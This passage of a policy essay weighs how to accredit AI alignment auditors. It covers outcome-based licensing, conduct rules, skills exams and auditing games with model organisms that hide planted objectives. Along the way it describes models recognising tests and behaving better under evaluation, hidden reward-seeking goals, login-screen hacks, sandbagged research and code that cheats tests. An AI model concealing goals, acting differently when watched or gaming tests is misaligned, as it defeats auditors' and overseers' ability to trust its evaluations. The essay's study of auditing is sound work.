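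Under the clearinghouse, an auditor's income would not depend on the goodwill of the company it examines. Siegel Singh told Jefferson Public Radio that letting AI labs pay evaluators directly could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings before 2008, and Anthropic has endorsed her idea of pooling the money. Brundage and colleagues also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the client.

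Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that private auditors should test the models under government oversight, rather than the government testing them itself, because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and weakened the role of their expertise. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president who could pressure an agency's scientists might also pressure the people who accredit and assign auditors.

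Another weakness is that the scheme is opt-in, so a developer with something to hide could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law gave it a strong reason to join. Neutral assignment would remove one source of bias, but it wouldn't help an impartial auditor whose tests can't find the problem.

### Licensing auditors by their results

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that the government judge private regulators by their results. The government sets an outcome, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and private regulators apply for licences by showing that their approach achieves it. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government audits the regulators and can withdraw the licences of those that fall short.

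The scheme has officials decide how much risk the public accepts, because they are accountable to voters, and leaves the technical work to private experts, who can keep up with the technology when officials can't. It also gives private firms a reason to invent better tests, which Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to build.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary version, in which developers who undergo verification would receive a trusted signal and legal clarity. Scholl, who opposes both schemes, writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Fathom's verifiers, unlike Hadfield and Clark's regulators, could not penalise a developer. Freedman and Hadfield now support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would create licensed verification organisations to judge whether a company's safety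 framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds.

Judging auditors by outcomes works well when the outcomes are frequent and visible. A government could soon tell from crashes per million miles whether a regulator of self-driving cars was any good. But severe misalignment should be rare, and a model may hide it. Suppose that, without any audits, one model in a hundred would fail severely each year. An auditor that covered five models and couldn't find any problems would still have about a 95% chance of a year without a severe failure. The government would need many years, or a disaster, to tell that auditor from a good one. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances, and alignment may be one of the harder cases.

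### The answer to checkbox auditing

Critics fear that auditors with a credential will work through a list of required steps without trying to find anything. Brundage and colleagues share the concern, citing Goodhart's Law, the tendency of people to chase a measure once it becomes a target. They also note that standards usually take years to update, while AI can change within months. They write that standardisation "should not lock in immature practices", and propose keeping the goals of an audit stable while letting the practices change. Auditors would choose their own methods and could widen an investigation partway through.

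As it stands, that sentence expresses only a hope, because it doesn't make anyone responsible for noticing that a test has stopped working or give anyone a reason to pay for replacing it. The freedom to choose methods also conflicts with another of their aims, comparing audits of different companies.

Other parts of their plan are mechanisms, but each covers only part of the problem. A certificate would expire when the model changed in an important way, which would force a new audit but not a better test. The field also hasn't agreed on what counts as an important change. Their proposed public reports on audit quality could show how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, but auditors trained in the same methods may all reach the same wrong conclusion.

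Hadfield and Clark have the best answer in principle, which is to make licences depend on results. An auditor with a useless checklist should then eventually lose its licence, and the government doesn't have to choose the right method in advance. But in alignment, it is hard to get results to judge auditors by. Tests on models with planted objectives could provide some, but only if the licensing authority required them and kept making them harder. Fathom's voluntary scheme needs this requirement even more, because a developer that mainly wants legal protection has an incentive to choose the least demanding licensed verifier.

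The clearinghouse would stop developers from shopping for an easy auditor. Siegel Singh also suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work, which would address weak methods more directly. A rival would have good reason to point out that a test had missed something. Developers' secrets would limit how much an evaluator could share, but this is one of the few ideas in these proposals that could expose a bad method before an accident does.

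Supporters of outside audits also disagree about whether making them compulsory would help. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. A law can make a developer admit an auditor and run the listed tests, but an auditor who wants to follow up something odd outside that list will still need help from the developer's staff.

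## The case for waiting

Almost nobody in this debate thinks the methods are ready. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes AI auditing as "developing but still immature" and says that predicting a model's worst-case risks from tests remains difficult. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, even a writer from Fathom concedes that "we're nowhere near the science serious oversight needs".

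Those who favor waiting fear that accrediting auditors now would entrench today's methods, encourage checkbox auditing and give the public false assurance about the models. Each concern needs to be assessed separately, because better methods would resolve some of them but do little about others.

### How a method could become fixed

An accreditor needs a syllabus to examine alignment auditors, and the syllabus can include only techniques that exist. It would probably include the long automated conversations that Anthropic uses, in which one model probes another and a separate judge model scores the result, because this technique covers a lot of behaviour and produces scores that an examiner can check.

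Another reason to wait is that the organisations that might write the standards know the subject well but are likely to write down what they already do. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance, the wider business of checking AI systems. They found strong support for shared standards but little agreement on who should set them, and people from several organisations suggested their own organisation. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* criticises a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded standards body that would develop its first tests "in consultation with Frontier Labs". The body would start writing tests independently only later, with no date set.

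Once an accreditation exam exists, training courses will teach it. Audit firms will hire people who can write test scenarios, buy software that runs the test conversations, and build up years of scores to compare each model with the last. A new method would make much of this less valuable, so the firms best placed to notice that the test had stopped working would also lose the most by admitting it.

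Auditors also have a legal reason to stay with the list. An auditor who replaces the automated conversations with a better technique and misses a hidden goal may have to explain to a client or a court why it abandoned the recognised procedure. If it misses the same goal using the listed test, it can answer that it did what competent auditors do. It could run both tests, but there is rarely time, and an auditor with time for only one will choose the one on the list. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

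This technique may already be losing its value. It works only if a model behaves roughly the same in the test as in real use, and recent Claude models increasingly suspect they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they think nobody is watching. A model that recognised every scenario as a test could score very well, and an accreditor who looked only at the scores would see no reason to change the syllabus.

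Audits of hiring software offer a small preview. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits and prescribes one measure, the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Several of the people Groves and her colleagues interviewed thought the ratio was a poor proxy for the risks, partly because it ignores accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would do well on it. Other interviewees still valued the law for making audits normal.

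Of the three claims, the entrenchment claim depends most on methods being immature. Established professions also entrench their methods, but entrenching a good test does much less harm. The claim is also still a prediction, since nobody has run an accreditation scheme for alignment auditors long enough to observe entrenchment.

A syllabus that specified techniques would go out of date. An accreditor could leave them out, but accreditation would then reveal little about whether an auditor can find anything. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, suggest that policymakers can require an assessment without specifying its contents, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. But vague requirements are hard to audit against. One interviewee in *Going pro?* complained that under a generic standard such as ISO 42001, the assurance provider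 decides for itself what is acceptable.

### Why a legal duty can lower effort

O'Shaughnessy says that companies do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. This is probably because a legal duty changes what the client wants from the audit. A safety team that hires an auditor voluntarily wants to know the answer, so its engineers have a reason to help investigate a strange result. If the law requires the audit, the company wants a report that the regulator will accept. Anything the auditor finds beyond the required steps can delay the release or help somebody sue, and it doesn't improve the company's standing with the regulator.

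Rules that require only that a process exist make this worse. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some ISO 42001 criteria with very little effort or an enormous amount. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems, similarly warns that unless security auditors test real outcomes, compliance could become "a box-checking exercise" in which organisations improve their metrics without much improving their defences.

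Entrenching today's methods would harm alignment auditing more than most fields, because some of its best discoveries come from following up something odd. Anthropic's staff found the login-screen hacks that way, after earlier tests had missed them. An auditor hired to run only those earlier tests would have reported nothing wrong.

The guidelines behind O'Shaughnessy's remark are the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which he wrote with Miranda Bogen and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva. The three think the New York hiring law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and warn that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". According to Jefferson Public Radio, they also recommend that audits examine the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology. Examining incentives would help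 with the login problem, since it began with what the training rewarded, but a checklist can cover incentives as superficially as anything else.

Bauer-Kahan holds the opposite view, that strong requirements prevent testing for show. This may be true of careless developers, since a law can make them do work they would otherwise skip. But a developer that already publishes fifty pages on alignment may cut back to what the law requires. There are only a few frontier developers, so a drop in effort at one careful company could cancel out much of what the law achieves elsewhere.

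A company can do the least required with a mature test just as easily as with an immature one, so waiting for better methods wouldn't solve this problem. Better methods would limit the damage, because the minimum would catch more. The argument is against badly written audit mandates, and it applies far more to Illinois, which will require yearly audits, than to California's voluntary designation.

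### Auditors who compete on speed and cost

Scholl's objection would apply even if the tests were excellent. In his July 2026 essay on the licensing proposals of Freedman and of Hadfield and Clark, he predicts that developers will choose the quickest and cheapest verifier that meets the government's minimum, so a verifier that spends longer looking for hidden goals will lose customers to one that doesn't.

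The threat of losing a licence is supposed to prevent this. Scholl replies that the penalty may come many years after the bad work, or be too small to matter, while the lost business is immediate. Credit rating agencies faced the same choice before the 2008 crash, and they had government approval. He also cites the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, who were fined just $745,000.

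Customers might not push for thorough verification either. Scholl thinks some AI buyers would find light verification attractive, because it lets the developer concentrate on features and because neither side bears the full consequences if the system seriously harms others. By contrast, someone who buys a building wants strict fire codes because they could lose the building.

Freedman also argued that independent verification could "insulate the facts" from politics. Scholl answers that the safety of vaccines has not kept them out of politics. He is right that a licence can't take the politics out of a safety finding, but government testers face this problem just as much as private ones.

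Freedman and Hadfield returned to the subject in August without mentioning Scholl or the rating agencies. They argue that licensing would create a market for verification and draw in engineers, security researchers and insurers. They also compare a verifier's approval to a clean financial audit, which investors have learned to expect. But a bigger market wouldn't resolve Scholl's objection that verifiers will compete on the wrong things however many there are.

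The FRONTIER Act, which Freedman and Hadfield support, goes somewhat further. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinionated commentary on the bill by amuse on X, the Department of Commerce would license the verifiers under rules on conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would examine the market every year for capacity, independence and barriers to entry. An annual review could reveal trouble long before a disaster. But it could find no problem on any of those points even if every verifier used the same weak test.

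The clearinghouse proposed by Garcia and Siegel Singh addresses Scholl's argument more directly, because developers would no longer choose their auditors. Scholl anticipates this kind of remedy and writes that assigning auditors at random would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The Federation of American Scientists proposal would fund new audit firms, which could replace some of that competitive pressure if the clearinghouse gave more work to firms that found more problems.

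Competition between certifiers can also lower the standard of the credential. Faveri and colleagues note that several organisations already train and certify AI auditors, and may attract students by being cheaper and faster than their rivals. They propose that government set a minimum standard, which is a reason for official action sooner.

Evaluators already face time pressure without any licences. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, five business days with its Astra model, and SecureBio got four. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. Waiting to accredit auditors would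 leave that imbalance in place.

### From a qualified auditor to a safe model

False assurance could arise without anyone lying. A firm accredited for certain audits examines a model, finds no hidden goal, and lists in its report everything it couldn't test. The developer announces that a state-designated verifier has audited the model. Its customers read only the announcement, and some conclude that the state has found the model safe.

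Groves and her co-writers cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market. This supports the worry that accrediting auditors would falsely reassure people, since a real credential would seem to confirm that belief. It also shows that people can be falsely reassured when no credential exists.

Comparisons with ordinary products make alignment auditing seem more mature than it is. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that independent laboratories test the battery in a vacuum cleaner to make sure "it isn't going to catch on fire". The comparison fairly describes what auditing should become, but battery testers already know a good deal about what makes batteries burn. They also don't have to consider, as alignment auditors do, that the thing they are testing might behave better in the laboratory than in use.

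Auditors have warned for years that audits can make people too confident. In its early statement of purpose, Apollo Research accepted that this overconfidence could make audits do more harm than good. An auditor might honestly misjudge how much a test proves, or a developer might use the audit as a "fig leaf". Developers might also do less safety work themselves because they expect the auditor to catch problems, and then use the auditor as a legal shield after an accident.

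Apollo also explained why a clean result proves little. Behavioural tests can at best show that a model has a dangerous capability, since a failure to find one may only mean that the auditor didn't ask in the right way. And if developers keep changing a model until it passes, they will remove the faults that tests can detect, so the bad models that still pass will tend to be the ones that are good at deception. Apollo thought better interpretability tools, which explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it, could eventually support stronger guarantees.

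In September Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI under human control, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much about a model outside the specific settings of a test. He also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

Despite their doubts, evaluators are not asking governments to wait. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish and disclose their conflicts of interest, and they want companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. AEF-1 also covers working conditions and conflicts. Neither the letter nor AEF-1 would commit an accreditor to a particular test. Apollo thought licensing might reduce undeserved seals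 of approval from lax auditors.

The strongest argument for waiting is that accreditation could give false assurance about auditors' methods. Officially accrediting an auditor whose tests can't rule out a hidden goal in a model encourages people to believe that someone can rule one out. With better tests, people would still mistake an auditor's competence for proof that a model is safe, but they would be wrong less often. Until then, an accreditor could reduce the confusion by requiring auditors to state their limits prominently, though it would have little control over how developers summarised those limits in their marketing.

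### Newcomers with better methods

Credentials can also keep out the people most likely to improve the field. A small university group might develop a good way to read hidden goals from a model's internals, but have no quality manual and no experience auditing a frontier developer. If developers give deep access only to accredited firms, the group can't test its method on frontier models, so it can't gather the evidence it needs to become accredited. Meanwhile, the established firms keep using the tests in the accreditation syllabus.

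Groves and her co-writers found that certification requirements involve a trade-off that is hard to avoid. Broad, simple requirements let more people in but reveal less about their skill, while narrow ones, or a demand for real audit experience, keep people out. One interviewee suggested separate levels for newcomers and experienced auditors. Another said many people with deep expertise "don't need another certification", so an early certificate might mainly attract people without a reputation.

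According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen and her co-writers warn of capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators, and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competitors. Freedman counts only a few dozen organisations in the field, so even a modest entry requirement could leave developers with very few auditors to choose from. A future accreditor would naturally consult those same firms about changing the requirements.

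Mature professions have this problem too, but it does more harm in alignment because some of the best methods probably don't exist yet. An accreditation scheme could limit the harm by giving uncredentialed researchers protected access to frontier models, for example by requiring accredited firms to include them in some audits. Without that access, the people who could show that a listed test had stopped working might never get the chance.

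## The case for accrediting conduct and skills before methods

An accreditor can check whether an auditor is honest, independent of the developer and good at weighing evidence, and it can do this without approving any particular test for hidden goals. People who hold the middle position would have accreditors check these qualities first and approve methods later.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes this sequence for organisations like California's IVOs. For now, the designating body would check their technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field and documented quality control, because it can verify these today. It would require them to use validated methods as such methods appear. The paper focuses mostly on everyday uses of AI, such as classroom tutors, but the argument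 applies at least as well to alignment audits, whose methods are less settled.

### Why Britain started with people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes a firm uses (such as a bias audit), and accrediting the firms themselves. The government chose to begin with individuals.

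Their main objection to certifying processes was that good practice is still emerging, so certifying a process might mean "inferring consensus where it does not exist". A certificate is also static, which makes it harder for a firm to change its service as practice improves. They also worried about cost. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have stayed out because of the expense. An alignment auditor who waited that long would be using the procedure on models that didn't exist when the certifier examined the procedure.

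Officials thought accrediting firms was also premature. The firms' services vary too much for one general set of requirements, and there are few standards to accredit against. UKAS, the national accreditation body, was running a pilot for organisations that certify companies under ISO 42001, but that standard covers how companies manage AI.

Certifying people looked more promising to officials, partly because cybersecurity offered a model. The UK Cyber Security Council has a general standard of competence for the profession and separate frameworks for its specialisms. But officials thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body for AI assurance. They wanted a consortium to spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information auditors need from clients. A certificate or register could follow, perhaps starting with AI auditing,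 which they considered mature compared with the rest of the assurance market. Most of the auditing they had in mind, though, did not involve searching for hidden goals.

The government launched the consortium in June 2026. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs it, and the trade association techUK leads its industry advisory group, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, published after the launch, describes the code and the skills framework as tasks still to be done, and the consortium doesn't appear to have published either. It isn't late, since its first year runs until June 2027. But California must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, so it probably won't have a finished British framework to borrow.

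An advantage of certifying people is that a personal certificate could cover an auditor on Anthropic's own staff as easily as one at METR. The roadmap doesn't mention this because it is about outside firms.

The difficulty is deciding what to teach. Research by the government and the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance providers train their auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. In alignment, that leaves only a handful of developers and evaluators able to teach the work, so a syllabus would probably reflect their habits. The government is spending £11 million on new assurance tools, which could help keep the syllabus from settling too early.

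### Rules of conduct

Conduct is the easiest part to agree on. In September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio counted more than 200 signatories. They include Brundage and Freedman, who want accreditation soon, and Miranda Bogen, who has warned about badly designed audits.

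The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. A developer should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. It should give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Evaluators should be able to take their findings directly to the developer's board. The developer could ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as privacy, security or intellectual property. The signatories also want protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

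An accreditor of auditors could enforce only some of this. It could withdraw accreditation from an auditor who hid a conflict of interest, but it couldn't make a developer open its code. It could forbid accredited auditors to accept worse terms, which would work well if the law required developers to hire an accredited auditor. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer could hire an unaccredited one instead.

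The companies have already bargained over these conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised editorial independence in September, but on 5 October they were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over whole reports and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic's rule for new firms conflicts with the letter's demand for full editorial control, and it affects the auditors with the least reputation to bargain with.

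Access has also fallen short. In November OpenAI named four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that Apollo will spend four months inside the company, but OpenAI can choose which staff it speaks to and withhold information for reasons such as security. Transluce will see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance. Transluce had helped to set the conditions, since its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, but it still accepted less.

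The Forum also has a written standard, AEF-1, which turns similar principles into about 19 pages of requirements and a checklist. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist has large gaps. One question is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the recorded answer was "No". METR apparently disclosed the talks, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, but the checklist didn't require it to disclose them.

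He also points out that AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its own evaluator but doesn't expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

These gaps are a fairly good argument for starting with conduct, because other professions have already worked out how to close them. The scientific journal PNAS asks its contributors about competing interests over the previous 48 months, and California's registry has a 12-month rule for some former employees of the audited company. Either rule could be copied quickly, without any advance in AI research. It is harder to write a rule that keeps evaluators from being influenced by the hope of being invited back.

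Conduct rules can also cover the audit report. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators disclose uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error, and withhold details that would help someone misuse a model or spoil the test. An alignment auditor could follow that rule with any technique.

### Credentials that expire

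Rules about honesty can last for decades, but technical skills in this field go out of date quickly. Drawing on cybersecurity, CDEI noted that the more detailed a certificate is, the shorter the time it may stay valid. An alignment credential could therefore certify ethics for a long term and technical work for a shorter one.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest periodic recertification, citing a privacy qualification that holders renew every two years. That interval is probably too long for the technical part of an alignment audit, because models change quickly. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and had a successor by December. Auditors should have to examine a recent model to renew, because problems can go unnoticed when the model is outdated, as happened with Anthropic's login-screen hacks.

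Making accreditation expire removes auditors who have stopped keeping up, but it doesn't update the exam. If nobody rewrites the questions, auditors will pay a fee every year to be tested on outdated methods. Frequent renewal also costs a five-person laboratory a much larger share of its income than it costs a large accounting firm. The accreditor could reduce this burden by retesting auditors only on what has changed.

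### A scope that can change

Accreditation normally covers a list of specified tests, and an organisation that wants to add one has to apply again. Some laboratory accreditors also offer a flexible scope. They examine how the laboratory validates new methods, then let it add methods within an agreed field without applying again. The laboratory keeps a list of its additions, which the accreditor checks at the next inspection.

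An alignment auditor might be accredited in "searching language models for hidden objectives". If it invented a way to detect a goal from the signals inside a network, it could try the technique on models with planted objectives, record the results and use the technique on a frontier model the following week. If somebody later sued, the auditor could show that its accreditation covered the new technique, which would remove one of the main reasons to stay with an old test.

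The weakness is that the auditor would be judging a method it invented and wants to sell. Kalkar and her co-writers argue that an IVO can't credibly certify its own methods, and they propose that universities or measurement institutes run the validation studies and share the test materials. An auditor could then add a technique as soon as an outside institution had tested it, which would be slower but much easier to trust.

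A flexible scope could also become too broad. An auditor might begin with single chatbots and move on to large groups of AI agents without anyone checking whether its skills still applied. Anka Reuel told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds more reasons for results to vary, and she called the outcome "a mess". Kalkar and colleagues would limit each designation to defined categories of work. A move from one agent to hundreds should probably count as a new category.

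Governments can keep the scheme small while they learn, because a few organisations can change their procedures far more easily than hundreds can. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut passed a pilot programme in May 2026 that lets the state select at most five IVOs.

### Results instead of techniques

Aviation regulators often use performance-based requirements, which CDEI describes as stating "what to do" but not "how to do it". For an alignment auditor, the requirement could be an exam. The accreditor supplies ten models, some with a planted objective, and the auditor has to identify those models and their objectives using any technique it likes. A newcomer with a better method would get a better score, and the accreditor would never have to write a technique into its rules.

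Unlike the real-world outcomes by which Hadfield and Clark would judge private regulators, an exam produces results whenever the accreditor wants them.

Kalkar and colleagues would go further and, where possible, include simulated cases in evaluators' ordinary work without telling them. An auditor who knows it is being tested may be unusually careful. Hiding a test model would be difficult, because there are few frontier models and the developer would have to help disguise it as a real release. It would be more practical to plant a fault in a batch of transcripts or training records and see whether the auditor notices.

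An exam can also teach auditors to pass the exam rather than to audit well. If researchers plant objectives in test models the same way every year, auditors will learn to recognise traces of the planting, which may be absent when a goal arises by accident. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that published tests can leak into training data, so that a model can in effect study for them. If the pass mark is seven out of ten, a firm under commercial pressure has little reason to pay for the skill needed to score nine.

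Leaving techniques out of a standard isn't enough by itself. *Outline proposed zero draft standard AI testing evaluation verification and validation*, from the US standards agency NIST, proposes a broad framework for testing AI that would not prescribe methods, because they are changing so fast. Such a framework shouldn't entrench any methods, but an auditor could follow it faithfully and still be unable to find a hidden goal.

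### A standing board

Manheim and his colleagues think fixed audit standards do harm because they multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT changed its underlying model and began handling images, so an audit standard written for its first version would soon have been useless. In early 2023, programmers began using language models to carry out multi-step plans, which earlier audits hadn't tested for.

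They propose a permanent board to write and revise audit standards, with auditors, companies, regulators and the public taking part. Their models include the board that sets American accounting standards, which issues guidance whenever a new problem arises. The AI board would rely mainly on principles, with some minimum rules. They argue that if a rule requires developers to report whether they used a particular safety method, developers will use that method to satisfy the rule, whereas a general duty to be transparent would let them adopt better methods.

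Suppose a new model writes that it suspects a test in most of an auditor's scenarios. The auditor could ask the board whether a good score still supports the claim that the model has no hidden goal. The board might answer within weeks that it doesn't, unless the auditor adds evidence from the model's internals or from real use. Every accredited auditor would have to follow that guidance, so none would lose customers for being the first to admit that the test had stopped working.

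For this to happen, the board must hear about failures. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report the safety problems they find, even those the developer fixes before release. An accreditor could add a duty to report the problems an audit missed. That would make a permanent body responsible for noticing when a test no longer works. Expiry and flexible scope don't do this. Of the four designs, a board with this reporting duty seems the best protection against entrenchment.

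Manheim and colleagues concede that a board would not by itself prevent regulatory capture, and the field of alignment auditing is small enough to make capture likely. Bak-Coleman, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), complains that the Forum's members share funders and personnel, citing a METR board member who had been a founding adviser to Transluce. A board made up of the same people might be slow to declare a test they favour obsolete. The law could also undo the board's work if a statute gives weight to audits under a named edition of a standard, because developers could then keep using that edition after the board has replaced it.

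### Honest auditors who find nothing

Some supporters of strict accreditation would say that conduct rules let incompetent auditors through, because an auditor can disclose every investment and turn down every job offer and still not know how to find a hidden goal. Kalkar and colleagues add that even skill is not enough, because applying a method properly doesn't show that the method can support the auditor's claims.

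Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face hack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" and admitted that he lacked good ways to oversee groups of AI agents working together. The researchers were capable, but the method they needed didn't exist, and an exam in ethics or general skill would not have supplied it. A conduct standard is supposed to produce candour like Greenblatt's, though, which benefits readers of the inquiry.

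A skills exam would at least remove the weakest auditors. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to prove that they can design an evaluation, interpret its results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. An examiner could give candidates audit records with the settings mislabelled, as Gray Swan's once were, and see who notices. Auditors will still need to catch such errors after today's tests have been replaced.

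A skills exam also brings in methods, because candidates need some tool to work with, and people who would rather wait can object to this. But an examiner can change the tool every year, while a method written into law or contracts is much harder to remove. A more serious risk is that the exam is too general. The British research found that knowledge of risks, regulation and ethics was essential for every kind of AI auditor. Somebody could have all of that knowledge without ever having read a model's transcripts, so a general certificate would need a separate alignment specialism to be much evidence of skill in alignment auditing.

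### How the public reads a credential

The other objection is that the public won't distinguish a credential for the auditor from a verdict on the model. A YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults gives this some support. The Engineering Council reports that 75% said they would trust an IT professional more if that person were on a public register and accountable to a code of conduct. YouGov did the survey for BCS, which campaigns for registration, and the question was about people, not AI systems. Still, most respondents said they would trust someone more because of a conduct credential alone.

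CDEI found that certification schemes can fail when users don't recognise them, so keeping the credential obscure wouldn't help. A scheme that is well known enough to influence developers could also mislead their customers.

Careful naming would reduce the problem. California's term "independent verification organization" suggests that somebody has verified the model, while "registered AI evaluator" implies less. Kalkar and colleagues also want auditors to publish what they examined, the overall result and its limitations for every evaluation, and to apply the finding only to the version tested. Auditors would have to disclose when no validated method exists for a question. An alignment auditor, for example, could state on the first page of the report that no validated method can rule out a hidden goal in the model.

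If a client left that sentence out and presented the report as proof of safety, an accreditor could require the auditor to correct the client publicly. Auditors would be reluctant to contradict a company that pays them, so they would need the protection from retaliation that the September signatories asked for.

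## How well alignment audits find what they look for

Nobody can score an audit of an ordinary model, because nobody knows which faults the model has. Researchers therefore test auditors on models with planted faults and count how often they find them. They call the exercise an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

An audit should be scored on both sensitivity, the share of flawed models in which it finds the flaw, and specificity, the share of models without the flaw that it correctly clears. Sensitivity alone is not enough, because an auditor who reported the flaw in every model would have perfect sensitivity without helping anyone tell which models have it. Most auditing games so far measure only sensitivity.

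### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a model. They gave the model the objective of getting high scores from its reward model, a separate program that rates answers during training. They planted the objective with documents that described the behaviour, then trained the model not to reveal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated and three found the objective.

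*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one successful approach, in which teams examined the model's internals with sparse autoencoders. These split the jumbled signals inside a network into separate features that a person can often label. The active features pointed to the objective.

This result was encouraging for interpretability, but it came from one model and four teams. Even if all four teams had been equally skilled, three successes out of four would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people cannot repeat the audit, because they now know the answer.

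### Automated auditors

AI agents can play the same auditing game hundreds of times because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three such agents.

The first agent investigates a model freely, using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. It found the objective from Marks's game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Because it tended to fixate on its first guess, Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were crucial to success.

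Another agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It surfaced 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person still had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post complained that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours: deliberately poor research work and code that passes a test by cheating.

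The 42% probably overstates the agent's performance, because Anthropic improved and measured the agent on the same game. Anthropic took steps to avoid tailoring the agent to the game, but it warns that the result may not be representative.

### Fourteen behaviours, fifty-six models

In AuditBench, the largest test of auditing tools so far, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

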